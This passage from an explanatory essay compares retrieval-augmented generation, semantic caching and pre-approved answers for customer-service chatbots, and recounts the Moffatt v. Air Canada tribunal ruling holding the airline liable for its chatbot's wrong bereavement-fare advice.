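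In simulations, this raised the share of requests that received vetted replies by up to 136% for chat and 290% for search. The simulations assumed a judge that never made a mistake, which may be close to realistic, since Claude Opus 4.5 agreed with people on 99 of 100 borderline pairs. But the delay can itself make answers inconsistent, because someone who asks the same question twice may get a generated reply the first time and a vetted one the second.

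### What each design costs

| | Retrieval-augmented generation | Semantic cache | Approved answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Any question that the documents can answer | Questions close to an earlier one, with a model for the rest | Questions that the authors expected |
| **Follow-up questions** | The model can use the conversation, but the search may miss the right passages | Risky, even when matching includes the conversation | The model can interpret them, but the reply stays fixed |
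| **Cost** | A search and a full reply from a model every time | Very little for a match, a full reply otherwise | A short model call, plus staff time to write and update replies |
| **Accountability** | The company can record which passages the model received, but nobody checks the reply before the user reads it | The company can trace the reply to an earlier one, which usually nobody checked | A named person can be responsible for each reply |

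The main advantage of a cache is that it saves time and computation. Yan and colleagues found that cached replies arrived about ten times faster than new ones. For questions about a film's plot, a few wrong replies may be acceptable in return. For questions about a medicine or a refund, I would choose approved answers and accept that the system will often have to pass the user to a person.

Approval does not make a reply correct, however, and a company cannot avoid responsibility for it by pointing to better information elsewhere.

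### When the chatbot and the website disagree

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket date. The reply linked to a page on the airline's site that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets, applied within a week of buying the first one and got no refund. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

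The dispute went to British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, as *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt, and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers rejected both arguments. He reasoned that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not.

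Moffatt had paid $1,630.36 for flights that should have cost $979.48. Rivers awarded the $650.88 difference plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02. A small-claims decision has limited weight in other courts, but its reasoning does not depend on how a chatbot produces its replies.

The decision in the Air Canada case does not show that a language model invented a policy, though people often cite it as an example of this. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The law firm McMillan, in *A Word of Caution*, notes that it may have been a rule-based program with scripted replies. If so, a person probably wrote the mistake, and the chatbot may have given the same wrong answer to every customer who asked.

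A RAG system that retrieved the bereavement page would have had the correct rule in its context but could still have misstated the rule. A semantic cache could have kept returning an old reply after the airline changed the page. An approved reply would have stayed wrong until somebody compared it with the page. A company can prevent these mismatches by keeping each rule in a single record that supplies both the web page and the chatbot, and by withdrawing every stored reply based on a rule whenever that rule changes.
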